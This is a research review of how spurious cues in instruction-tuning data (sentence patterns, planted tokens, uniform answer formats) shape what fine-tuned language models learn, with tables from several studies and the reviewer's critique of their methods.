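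OLMo is the only one of the four models known to have trained on these examples, and its scores don't fit the syntactic explanation very well. By the researchers' criteria, a model that relies on syntax rather than particular words should still do well in-domain when the wording is replaced with antonyms or nonsense. OLMo scored 46% with antonyms and 15% with nonsense, which looks more like reliance on words. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm what those models had trained on. They did not test any reasoning models. They also report that the form of a request can affect whether a model refuses it.

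*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach, changing the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. About 250 examples in Tülu 3's data ask when someone invented something he didn't, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the example answers deny that he did. When asked a question of this form, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Models trained on fewer of these examples, or with added questions about real inventions and correct answers, denied true facts less often and still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. This is much better evidence that a question's form can stand in for its content in realistic training data, although every example also contains the word "invent".

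Murray and colleagues also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, with labels such as "Context:", but without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The results of the comparison model, Qwen2 7B, hardly changed, so the new style probably had not made the questions themselves much harder.

### Eighty superfluous instructions

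The effects of words and grammar are easier to separate if the grammar stays fixed. Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, kept it fixed in tests of three models tuned on FLAN. They started with "Answer the following question without generating unrelated text", in which the last four words add nothing to the task. They then varied "unrelated" among ten words of similar meaning (including "unrelated" itself) and "text" among eight nouns typical of FLAN's wordings, such as "questions", "summaries" and "hypotheses". This gave 80 instructions that should all have the same effect as "Answer the following question" alone.

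To find the nouns, the researchers scored how characteristic each word was of each task in which it appeared, then averaged its scores. "Question" and "sentence" have almost equal totals, 7.601 and 7.615, but "question" averages 0.475 and "sentence" only 0.195 because, judging by the published scores, "question" appears in 16 tasks and "sentence" in 39. As a control, the researchers made 70 more instructions with seven low-scoring nouns, such as "messages" and "opinions".

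They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BBH, 23 hard tasks with various answer formats. The table gives MMLU accuracy first, then BBH accuracy, each averaged over the replacements for "unrelated".

| Noun in the added phrase | FLAN-T5 XL (3 billion parameters) | FLAN-T5 XXL (11 billion) | FLAN-UL2 (20 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added phrase | 47.1 / 33.7 | 52.5 / 41.0 | 53.1 / 34.5 |
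| "Text" | 46.8 / 30.3 | 49.1 / 33.1 | 48.8 / 20.9 |
| High-scoring nouns | 46.3 / 27.3 | 46.9 / 30.7 | 37.1 / 16.7 |
| Low-scoring nouns | 46.9 / 28.6 | 47.7 / 34.1 | 48.8 / 25.0 |

Any added phrase lowered the scores, so part of the drop comes from the instruction being unfamiliar and wordier. Comparing the two kinds of noun isolates the effect of task-specific words. The difference was 11.7 points on MMLU and 8.3 on BBH for FLAN-UL2, but less than a point on MMLU and at most 3.4 on BBH for the two smaller models. Suzuki and colleagues remark that larger models were affected more, but size may not be the reason, since there were only three models and one was from a different family.

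The effect varied widely between nouns. "Questions" lowered FLAN-UL2's performance on MMLU by 35.1 points and "answers" by only 1.2, although both nouns had high scores. "Definitions", one of the low-scoring nouns, lowered performance by 9.3 points on MMLU and 19.4 on BBH. The researchers had computed the nouns' scores from FLAN's original wordings, and they point out that "definitions" is frequent in a later version. That would fit their account, but they offered the explanation only after seeing the result.

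One BBH task asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and the answer should be yes or no. FLAN-T5 XXL often answered with an option label such as "(II)" instead. The word "plausible" also appears in FLAN's wordings for a multiple-choice task, so the model had probably learned to associate it with that answer format. The added phrase raised the model's score on this task, apparently because it weakened the association. Since the tests counted only exact matches, some of the score drops on other tasks may also come from correct answers in the wrong format.

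### What varied syntax would have to achieve

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* recommends more syntactic diversity within each subject area, but diversity alone would not remove the cue. Suppose a dataset is half geography and half cookery, with a different sentence pattern for each. The pattern then gives one bit of information, which is enough to identify the subject. If a rewriter (a language model that rewords the examples) turns each pattern into 20 new ones and the two sets don't overlap, the pattern still gives one bit. Each new pattern is rarer and perhaps harder to learn, but it identifies the subject just as reliably. The information falls to zero only when every pattern is equally common in both subjects, so the patterns need to be balanced across subjects in the same way that words are balanced across labels. The FLAN results suggest that telltale words would also need balancing,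 since a paraphrase can change the grammar and keep the word.

Nobody appears to have tested this. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* tests no remedy, and Suzuki and colleagues leave replacing the task-specific words to future work. The dataset in *FineInstructions* (2026) is far more varied than FLAN, with about 1.08 billion instructions made from 4.3 million templates, none of which accounts for more than 0.09% of the total. But many of these templates suit only very specific material, such as a request for free apps that convert one file format to another, so they still reveal their subject despite being rare.

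Related experiments have tested whether training on paraphrased instructions makes a model less sensitive to rewording. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) trains a small model that controls a robot from camera images and written commands. Its training data had only 40 commands, and the researchers expanded each into 20 paraphrases. Without the paraphrases, the model's success on reworded commands was 12.3 points lower, while its scores on six kinds of non-linguistic change stayed the same. *RoParQ* (2025) and *Hallucination-R1* (2026) report that training on paraphrases also makes language models more consistent across rewordings of a question.

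Ordinary tuning can have a similar effect, though. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction. Sensitivity, measured as the standard deviation of a model's score across paraphrased instructions, fell by 54–71% in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models but did not change reliably in the 8-billion-parameter model. If an experiment only compares a model before and after training on rewritten instructions, researchers could therefore credit the rewriting with a gain that ordinary tuning would have produced.

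*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), another robot-control study, has a better design. It compares a model trained on paraphrased commands with a control model trained on the original commands, using otherwise the same data and the same number of steps. The control model remained sensitive to rewording, so the improvement came from the paraphrases. The researchers also gave the robot the wrong command to check that the model still used the instruction, since a model that ignores its instructions would also be unaffected by rewording.

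The same design would suit sentence patterns. One model would be trained on the original pairing of patterns and subjects, and the other on the same facts with the patterns shuffled across subjects. The vague sentences about "a fundamental association" would not work, because shuffling their forms would remove the only sign of which relation the question is about. The instructions would have to name the relation, so that a model could still find the answer from the meaning when the pattern no longer helped.

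## What experiments with planted cues show

A cue that arises naturally in a dataset is hard to study because so much else varies with it. Researchers can avoid this by planting the cue themselves, so that they know which examples carry it and can change how often it appears or what it competes with. Some planted cues almost completely determined a model's answers, while others had no measurable effect even when 90% of the examples carried them.

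### Contaminated answers at two doses

For *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI planted patterns in the answers. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, solving school arithmetic problems, and writing text under constraints such as a maximum sentence length. Each example had a prompt, a correct answer and an incorrect one.

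Some of the patterns create a problem called feature ambiguity, in which the correct answer contains something unnecessary, such as a date, that the incorrect answer lacks. A model could then learn that answers with dates are good. Other patterns create distributional narrowness, in which the correct answers cover only a small part of what the task requires. For example, if every arithmetic answer is between 1 and 5, a model could learn to guess small numbers.

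The researchers planted each of nine patterns in either 10% or 90% of the examples. They trained three instruction-tuned Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using three methods, which produced 162 trained models in all. Supervised tuning trains the model to imitate the correct answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the correct answer relative to the incorrect one, without a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single answers marked good or bad, using a loss based on a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses.

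The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three models, first at the 10% dose and then at 90%.

| Planted pattern | Supervised tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: a common word in the solution | 55.1 / 56.7 | 77.5 / 78.1 | 80.2 / 80.7 |
| Arithmetic: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 / 64.3 | 78.7 / 77.9 | 80.0 / 75.1 |
| Passage: a particular word in the answer | 46.6 / 46.9 | 30.5 / 30.7 | 31.1 / 30.6 |
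| Passage: a date in the answer | 39.9 / 42.3 | 31.1 / 30.2 | 30.4 / 31.7 |
| Passage: answer found in the last 70% of the text | 43.9 / 32.0 | 30.5 / 30.1 | 30.2 / 29.0 |
| Passage: the answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 / 10.8 | 30.9 / 28.4 | 30.7 / 20.0 |
| Writing: a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 / 32.9 | 40.1 / 37.1 | 38.4 / 39.9 |

The table leaves out two writing tasks on which supervised tuning scored zero at both doses. Only three of the seven remaining patterns lowered the supervised models' accuracy at the higher dose.

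"No answer" was by far the most harmful cue, probably because it replaces a real answer, whereas a needless date can appear alongside a correct answer. The tests measured correctness and did not count how often the models inserted dates, so a model could have learned to insert them even though its scores held steady. Some of the planted words, such as "the" and "in", are also so common that most answers would contain them anyway.

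Accuracy on arithmetic rose by more than ten points when most of the training answers were between 1 and 5. The paper doesn't explain why. In its example, the researchers brought the answer into that range by adding a step to the problem (divide the result by 20), so the contaminated problems may have given the models practice with longer calculations.

It is also hard to tell how much harm the lower dose did, because there was no uncontaminated training set for comparison. If a model had fully acquired a habit at 10%, the experiment would show no effect.

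Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the preference methods, DPO and KTO, are more robust in arithmetic and that supervised tuning is better for questions about passages. This comparison is weak because the training settings differed. Supervised tuning went through the data three times rather than once, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) four times that of KTO and nearly seven times that of DPO. DPO's scores on the passage tasks stayed between 30.1% and 31.1% in seven of eight conditions, as one would expect if training had barely changed the models, in which case bad data could not have done them much damage.

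### One token and a small adapter

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, planted an instruction-side cue, a token in the text that the model had to classify. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and popular way of tuning a model. LoRA leaves each of the model's original weight matrices $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA trains 8,192 numbers at rank 1 and 524,288 at rank 64, instead of about 16.8 million weights.

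The researchers tuned models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on four classification datasets, including film reviews and financial statements. They inserted a date, a country name or an HTML tag into varying shares of the examples with one chosen label.

When every training example with the chosen label contained a single date, the date almost completely determined the prediction. The researchers put a date into all 25,000 texts of a test set, whatever their true label, and the tuned models gave 98–99% of them the label that went with the date. A model trained without the cue split the same texts 56% to 44% between the two labels.

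At a share of 50%, they measured the effect differently, by comparing each model's accuracy on clean texts with its accuracy on texts where the token was planted as in training. They call the difference "accuracy degradation", but accuracy is higher with the token because the token reveals the label. On film reviews, a single token raised the accuracy of a 335-million-parameter model by between 0.7 and 4.2 points, depending on the kind of token, its position and the rank.

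Information gain helps explain why the share matters so much. Suppose each label has 100 texts and the token appears only in texts with the first label.

| Share of the first label's texts with the token | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.31 |
| 75% | 0.55 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

At 100%, the presence or absence of the token determines every label, so the model can reach a low loss without learning anything else. At 50%, the token determines the label of only 50 of the 200 texts, and the model can classify the other 150 well only by learning the task.

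But the models may have relied on the cue despite the small differences at 50%. In the matched test, the token always comes with the correct label, so it can help only where the model would otherwise have been wrong. If a model gets 96% of clean reviews right and the token is planted in half of one label's reviews, following the token every time would correct only about 2% of that label's reviews. That would raise the accuracy averaged over the two labels by one point. Llama 3 8B gained 0.8 to 1.0 points on film reviews, even when the planted tokens made up 10% of each affected text's length. It may have mostly ignored them, or it may have had few mistakes left to correct. Planting the token in test reviews with the opposite label would have distinguished these explanations, much as HANS does for word overlap.

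The same problem affects the results on rank. When one token was planted in half of the label's examples, the 335-million-parameter model's gain rose with rank from 0.7 to 3.0 points for country names and from 0.7 to 2.8 for HTML tags, but fell slightly for dates. With many tokens per text, a higher rank reduced the gain, which for dates fell from 11.5 points at rank 1 to 4.0 at rank 64. The researchers infer that a larger adapter has enough capacity to learn the task as well as the cue.

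That may be right, but a rank-1 adapter may also have learned the task less well in the time available, leaving more mistakes for the token to correct. Longer training also reduced the gain. In the smallest model at rank 1, the gain fell from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000. Mateos Salles and colleagues say that longer training does not remove the problem, though here it removed about three quarters of the measured gain.

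Despite the paper's title, the weakness affects ordinary tuning of all the weights as well as LoRA. Tuning all the weights also left gains of 1.5 to 14.8 points on film reviews.

### Whether cleaning tools catch the token

Mateos Salles and colleagues then tested whether ordinary text-cleaning tools would remove a planted token before training. Grammar correctors mostly failed, leaving a planted name or number in place 70% to 95% of the time across three procedures. This is unsurprising, because a grammar corrector is supposed to preserve the author's wording.

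Paraphrasing worked better in one experiment. The researchers planted colours, country names, dates, exclamation marks and HTML tags in film reviews, then had two language models reword the reviews. The tokens survived in 3–21% of the reviews. Inserting a token produced a wrong prediction 50.1% of the time without paraphrasing and 18.8% of the time with it. The same kind of classifier misclassifies about 20% of these reviews without any planted cue, so paraphrasing may have removed nearly all of the effect if the measure counts every wrong prediction.

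A second experiment, with proper names and numbers, was less encouraging. Llama 3 8B kept them 57% of the time on average and Mistral 7B 67%. Gemma 7B kept only 15%, but it often produced fragments instead of paraphrases. Stray names are hard to remove because they can look like part of the meaning. One rewriter treated a country name at the end of a review as the subject of the film. In eight combinations of token pair, dataset and rewriter, chosen because more than 75% of the tokens had survived, inserting the opposite label's token changed 62–85% of the predictions. These were worst cases, but a developer who paraphrased a dataset without checking which words survived wouldn't know whether it was one of them.

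Counting tokens is a more direct check. Mateos Salles and colleagues define a spurious token as one that leaves much less uncertainty about the label than other tokens do. Before any cues were planted, few if any common tokens in their four datasets fit this definition, so a single repeated token would stand out. But their models could also learn from dates that were all different. The cue was then the presence of any date, which a count of individual dates would miss. Counting would reveal it only if someone already suspected dates and counted them as a category.

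### When two features predict the same label

An informal experiment from August 2026 tested, on a large scale, which feature a model uses when two fit the training data equally well. Planting one token at a time doesn't reveal this. The experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In one test, the training set contained Spanish passages with computer code, labelled X, and English prose, labelled Y, so both language and the presence of code predicted the label perfectly. When the model was then given Spanish prose and English passages with code, where the two features point to different labels, it assigned labels by language.

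They repeated this for 37 features, each with two values, such as formal or casual, and true or false. For each pair of features, a language model wrote passages with every combination of values, and a second model checked them. This worked for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. Each pair can be matched in two ways (for example, Spanish code against English prose, or English code against Spanish prose), which gives 1,326 contests.

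A single number for each feature, its strength, predicted the outcomes well. If $D_{AB}$ is the average log-odds with which the model follows feature $A$ rather than $B$ on the test passages, then approximately

$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two strengths. This is how chess ratings work, with one rating per player and the difference between two ratings predicting the result. A difference of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of the stronger feature. The researchers fitted the strengths with one pair left out, predicted that pair, and repeated this for every pair. For fine-tuned models, they named the right winner in 92.4% of cases.

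The language of the passage and "leetspeak", in which digits replace some letters, were among the strongest features. Both affect the whole text. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. For example, a model trained on emotional falsehoods and neutral truths grouped a neutral passage with the truths even though every sentence in it was false. Exaggerating the weaker feature moved the result by 3.7 units of log-odds on average, enough to reverse many close comparisons but not the clear ones. In a larger, 27-billion-parameter model, all of these safety-related features became stronger, and harmfulness increased the most.

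The strength scores don't fully predict which of two features a model will learn. When confident, happy passages had one label and hedged, sad passages had the other, the model learned mood. When the researchers swapped the moods, so that confident passages were sad and hedged ones were happy, it learned confidence. If only strength mattered, the model would have learned the same feature both times. Training was also unstable when the two features had similar scores, and about 40% of those runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label.

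AI tools carried out much of the work on the experiment, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct. The main worry is the quality of the generated passages.

The main experiment also studies classifiers, which predict a single label, rather than assistants, which write whole answers. Some smaller tests trained the model to behave differently on the two kinds of passage, for instance cheerfully or gloomily. When the features differed greatly in strength, the model relied on the same ones as in the main experiment. This is some evidence that the ranking also holds for assistants, but the tests covered only simple behaviours in a small model.

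### Choosing which cues to clean first

Frequency alone is a poor basis for deciding which patterns to clean. In Shuieh and colleagues' experiments, a needless date in most of the answers did not lower accuracy, while a stock "no answer" severely reduced it. A developer who cares mainly about correctness should therefore start with patterns that can replace the content of an answer, such as a stock refusal, before those that only add to it.

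For cues in the instruction, the number of counterexamples probably matters more than the number of examples that fit. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pretrained models such as BERT coped with spurious correlations by generalising from a small number of counterexamples. When counterexamples were scarce, these models did as badly as models trained from scratch. In the feature-strength experiment, too, the number of counterexamples mattered rather than their proportion. So a cue that appears in 2% of a dataset and always goes with the same answer may be more urgent to fix than one that appears in 20% and has many counterexamples.

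This could greatly reduce the work of cleaning, since a developer might need to rewrite only enough examples to create the exceptions. The developer would still have to choose which examples to rewrite. NC State (2025) reports that models learn a spurious correlation mainly from a handful of the examples that contain it, and describes a method for finding and deleting them. If that holds for instruction data, it would make sense to rewrite those examples first.

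The results on cue strength are another reason to look at what the data is supposed to teach. A strong cue does little harm if the intended lesson is even stronger. The danger is greatest when the lesson is subtle, such as correcting a user's false claim, and a conspicuous cue accompanies it. If one group of writers wrote all the answers that correct the user in formal prose, and another group wrote the answers that agree in a casual style, a model could learn to match the style and never learn when a correction is needed.

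Exceptions are also least effective in these cases. The researchers added a full set of passages in which the two features disagreed, labelled them by the weaker feature, and held back the opposite combination for the test. The model followed the weaker feature on the held-back passages in 69% of cases, but it consistently failed when the difference in strength was above about 12.7. Most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying. Naming the intended feature in the prompt often helped too, but when that feature is this weak, rewriting the answers until both groups contain the same mix of styles would be safer.

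## Rewriting answers to a fixed format for each task

A rewriter can give all answers to one kind of task the same layout while keeping their content. *Reformatted Alignment* (Fan et al., 2024) does this with ReAlign. The researchers wrote a format by hand for each of 46 tasks and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite existing answers to fit. Because people decide what a good answer looks like and the model only applies their format, fewer of the model's own mistakes should get into the data.

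### How ReAlign rewrites an answer

A classifier first assigns each instruction to a task, such as writing an email or checking a fact. The classifier, a tuned Llama 2 13B model, chose the right task for 78.3% of 143 test questions, so it may match more than a fifth of instructions with the wrong format.

Each format is a short written description of how to lay out an answer. An email has a subject line, a greeting, an introduction, a body and a closing, while a fact check gives the answer and then an explanation. The researchers based the formats on user preferences and on weaknesses in how GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard laid out their answers. They leave stories, poems and some other kinds of answer unchanged, because no standard format suits them.

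For five tasks that depend on outside knowledge, including fact checks and open questions, the pipeline also searches Google and keeps the top five results as evidence.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then receives the question, the original answer, the format and any evidence. It is prompted to copy the answer if the format doesn't suit the request, and otherwise to change only the format, keeping the meaning and information. This rule is hard to keep when evidence is included. In one example, the question is whether a robotic vacuum can clean both carpets and hard floors, and the original answer is "True". The new answer is a four-sentence paragraph that names a particular vacuum cleaner.

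Several filters restore the original answer when the rewriting seems to have failed. One checks that code has not appeared or disappeared in coding tasks. Another rejects rewritten answers to exam questions if they lack the correct result. The exam category excludes maths problems, for which the researchers describe no similar check.

The most general filter restores the original answer if the rewrite is less than half as long. This catches cases where GPT-3.5 Turbo returned only the sentences it had changed, which it sometimes did. But it would also reject a good rewrite that cut a rambling 500-token answer to 200 tokens. The researchers also generated two rewrites each time and kept the longer one, which also favors longer answers. ReAlign is therefore poorly suited to correcting a habit of long answers.

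### A counting problem before and after

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to count the whole numbers from 100 to 499 that contain a repeated digit. The original answer, written in prose, starts with all 400 three-digit numbers below 500 (4 × 10 × 10) and subtracts the 288 with no repeated digit (4 × 9 × 8) to get 112. Partway through, it includes a stray remark about assuming that the second digit can be 0.

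ReAlign's format for maths puzzles consists of a brief analysis, a list of steps, a second list with a detailed explanation, and then the result and a conclusion. The rewritten answer drops the stray remark, restates the problem, puts the three calculations in a numbered list, and explains the choices for each digit in two bullet points. It then gives the result twice, in nearly the same words, under separate headings.

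This rewrite mostly changes the layout and repeats the result, without adding any new calculations. The original gave reasons alongside the calculations, and the rewrite puts those reasons after all the calculations. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the calculations can't help it get them right, although learning to write one might still be useful. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the average answer became two and a half times as long, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have added much more there than it did here.

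### Results on two models from 2023

Fan and colleagues tuned Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on three general datasets: Open-Platypus, No Robots and Alpaca. Open-Platypus has 25,000 questions from 11 sources, mostly about science and logic, and No Robots has 10,000 examples by skilled human writers. The rewriter substantially changed 28.5% of the answers in Open-Platypus, 15.9% in No Robots and 29.9% in Alpaca.

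The table lists the score for training on the original answers first, then the score for training on the ReAlign version. AlpacaEval scores are win rates in per cent, judged by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 graded answers on the other two benchmarks out of 10.

| Model and dataset | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Vicuna-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, Open-Platypus | 55.71 / 58.20 | 5.94 / 5.88 | 8.28 / 8.45 |
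| Llama 2 13B, No Robots | 44.25 / 48.13 | 5.48 / 5.62 | 7.31 / 7.51 |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 46.08 / 49.19 | 4.86 / 5.27 | 6.55 / 6.84 |
| Mistral 7B, Open-Platypus | 59.63 / 61.33 | 6.58 / 6.80 | 8.96 / 8.86 |
| Mistral 7B, No Robots | 44.22 / 48.26 | 5.44 / 5.46 | 7.32 / 7.68 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | 51.24 / 52.67 | 5.66 / 5.76 | 7.14 / 7.33 |

Most scores rose slightly. MT-Bench conversations have two turns, but ReAlign rewrites only the first turn of a training conversation. The second-turn score rose in three of the six cases and fell in the other three.

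The maths results are more striking. The researchers rewrote every answer in GSM8K and in MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after rewriting.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 46.77 / 56.63 | 57.62 / 62.47 |
| GSM8K | MATH | 5.02 / 5.46 | 7.68 / 9.02 |
| MATH | GSM8K | 14.48 / 25.17 | 28.35 / 38.21 |
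| MATH | MATH | 6.14 / 7.14 | 13.18 / 15.30 |

The researchers tested the Llama models' factuality on 100 questions from Natural Questions. GPT-4's average rating for the Open-Platypus model rose from 5.1 to 5.5 out of 10. In a readability test on Vicuna-Bench, both GPT-4 and people favoured the ReAlign models, though people declared more ties. Fan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 gave too much weight to surface format. Their prompt told it to consider format, so the readability test mainly confirms that the models learned the new layouts.

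Two ablations on Open-Platypus removed parts of ReAlign. The overall score, an average across the general benchmarks, was 6.18 for the original data and 6.24 for the full method. Without the search results, the score was again 6.18, so the new format alone did not measurably improve it on this dataset. When the researchers applied the format to every answer, whether or not it suited the request, the score was 6.17, although factuality rose to 5.6. Differences this small could easily be noise.

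Another experiment varied the share of Alpaca's answers that were rewritten in the new format. With 5% rewritten, Llama 2 13B achieved 67% of the general alignment gain it got from the full set of rewrites, though that full gain was only 0.27 points out of 10. The 5% appears to be a share of the whole dataset, since the full set of rewrites is 29.9%. If so, about a sixth of the rewrites produced two thirds of the gain. The model's scores on knowledge tests kept rising as the share increased, which suggests that the additional rewrites taught it something other than layout.

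### What could explain the gains

ReAlign may help because it removes inconsistent layouts, adds reasoning steps, lengthens answers or matches the judge's preferences. The researchers' best attempt to separate these causes was on GSM8K, where they had GPT-3.5 Turbo add step-by-step explanations without ReAlign's format and also tested two variants of the format.

| GSM8K training answers | Average tokens | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
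|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 131 | 46.77 | 61.25 |
| With added explanations | 342 | 48.60 | 53.37 |
| ReAlign | 328 | 56.63 | 68.16 |
| ReAlign, words and calculations kept apart | not given | 55.57 | 62.09 |
| ReAlign, equations in double angle brackets | not given | 57.01 | 63.61 |

The explanations lengthened the answers slightly more than ReAlign did, but they helped Llama much less and hurt Mistral. Length alone therefore cannot explain the GSM8K gains. The general datasets also provide evidence against length as the explanation, since ReAlign shortened the average Open-Platypus answer from 225 tokens to 207.

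Fan and colleagues conclude that good organisation matters more than explanations. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because the sample explanation in GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompt was also a numbered list. They also argue that formats closer to human habits work better, but Llama did slightly better with the brackets than without them. Mistral's score with the original data is 61.25% here but 57.62% in the main results. This unexplained difference of 3.63 points is not much smaller than the 4.85 points Mistral gained there.

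The maths scores don't depend on a judge's taste, but they can still depend on layout, because the researchers compared the last number in each answer with the correct one. This rule would mark the rewritten answer to the counting problem wrong, because its final sentence mentions 112 and then "less than 500". One of their sample explanations for MATH has the same flaw, ending with "4 rows of 8 people" when the answer is 4. If the explanations came after the original solutions, which the researchers don't specify, some of the explanation model's correct answers may have been marked wrong.

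*The Calibration Floor* (2026) shows how large such effects can be. It examines small and mid-sized models that seem to correct themselves when asked to revise an answer. With two exceptions, nearly all of the large gains came from repairing the answer's format rather than its content. Format repair is probably not the main reason for Llama's gain on GSM8K, because the original solutions already end with the answer on its own line. It is a more plausible explanation for the models trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, which had learned to answer a different kind of problem.

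An organised layout does not always help reasoning. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, asked models to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Requesting a format, without forcing the output to be valid, lowered the average accuracy of six open-weight models by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Three newer commercial models gained 1.2 to 2.5 points. The open-weight models recovered most of the loss when they answered freely and then reformatted the answer. ReAlign's rewriter also works in this order, but the model trained on its output has to reason and format at the same time. Perhaps a layout interferes less with reasoning when the model has been trained on it than when the prompt requests it.

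None of ReAlign's ablations separates layout from added reasoning. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) came closer in *SCAR*. They had chat models change the form of human answers while keeping the meaning, and discarded rewrites whose predictability differed too much from the original's. CodeLlama 7B solved 26.6% of test problems on the first attempt after training on 944 human coding answers, and 29.8% after training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewrites of them. The test runs the code, so a judge's preferences can't affect the score. For general questions, Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate rose from 1.93% to 3.64%.

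Li and colleagues attribute the gains to greater consistency of style. That fits the coding data, where the spread in vocabulary diversity fell from 24.2 to 8.2. In the general data, the spread fell only from 20.5 to 18.4, but the win rate nearly doubled. The rewriting also changed the style itself, and some styles may be easier for a model to learn than others. Rewriting answers towards the trained model's own style makes direct use of this possibility.

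The gains may also come from the rewriter's knowledge, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was more capable than either model Fan and colleagues trained. The evidence on this conflicts. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) reports that web answers rewritten by Llama 2 70B Chat were better training data than answers the same model wrote from scratch, which suggests that the original text added something beyond the rewriter's knowledge. But in Li and colleagues' general data, training on answers that model wrote from scratch gave a win rate of 6.25%, compared with 3.96% for its rewrites.

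A cleaner test would change only the layout and keep the content and length fixed. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes the opposite control, in which a rewriter replaced bad medical advice with sound advice but had to keep the format and tone and stay within 25% of the original length.

### Different styles for different qualities

A single format is unlikely to improve every aspect of an answer. *RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested this without any training. The researchers put one example question and answer in a base model's prompt, and GPT-4o scored the model's replies with and without the example on six qualities. The researchers then had GPT-4o restyle the examples in a three-part style (an introduction, a list and a summary), with more detail, in a conversational tone, or in all three ways at once.

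The table shows the average change in score for 20 ordinary, informative examples.

| Style of the example | Helpful | Factual | Deep | Engaging | Clear | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.19 | −0.56 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Three-part | 1.19 | 1.18 | −0.42 | −1.63 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| Lengthy | 1.60 | 1.37 | 0.42 | −1.47 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Conversational | 1.24 | 1.25 | −0.57 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
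| All three | 1.69 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

The three-part style, which resembles ReAlign's format for maths, made the replies clearer but shallower and duller. No style had much effect on safety.

That last result applies only to the informative examples. Hua and colleagues also restyled 20 examples chosen for their effect on safety, which in their original form raised the safety score by 1.93. A refusal style (decline, explain why, then offer guidance) increased the gain to 2.19, but the other four styles reduced it to between 0.04 and 0.31. Layouts meant to make answers clearer therefore removed nearly all of the examples' effect on safety, perhaps because the rewriting weakened the refusal or dropped it.

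GPT-4o both restyled the examples and scored the replies, so a bias toward its own style may have inflated some of the gains. On all three models tested, the set of restyled examples that scored highest on AlpacaEval also led to longer replies than the hand-written set it was compared with.

### Does a uniform format remove a cue or add one?

Rewriting answers to a fixed format for each task can make the task a perfect cue for the format. Suppose a dataset has 100 maths questions and 100 history questions, and half of the answers in each subject are lists, so knowing the subject does not help predict the layout. If a rewriter turns every maths answer into a list and every history answer into prose, the subject determines the layout, and the information gain rises from zero to 1 bit.

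The case for normalisation is that the original variation was mostly accidental. In a dataset assembled from 11 sources, layout may depend on the source, and a model could learn to associate a source's typical phrasing with its layout. Using a common format for each task removes this association. It also links layout to task, which is often desirable, since people expect a greeting in an email. Liang and Tian (2023) provide some support for normalisation, though for instructions rather than answers. In *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, they converted the instructions of several datasets to one format, and the model they trained did better on unseen instructions.

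The case against a uniform output format is that models can apply it where it does not belong. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) reports an extreme example. The researchers trained mT5, a multilingual model, on an inference task with the answers "True" and "False". After 300 steps, the model also answered 90% of trivia questions with "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it did the same with more than 99% of requests to translate English into German. *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of failure in Llama 2 models. After training on classification, they mostly produced labels when asked to write text.

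ReAlign is far from this extreme because it has many formats and leaves most answers in the general datasets unchanged. The greater risk is that a model identifies the task correctly but uses its usual layout when the user asked for another. Fan and colleagues suggest this is why forcing the format on every answer slightly lowered the general score. They did not test whether their models could drop a format on request, for example by solving a maths problem in one sentence.

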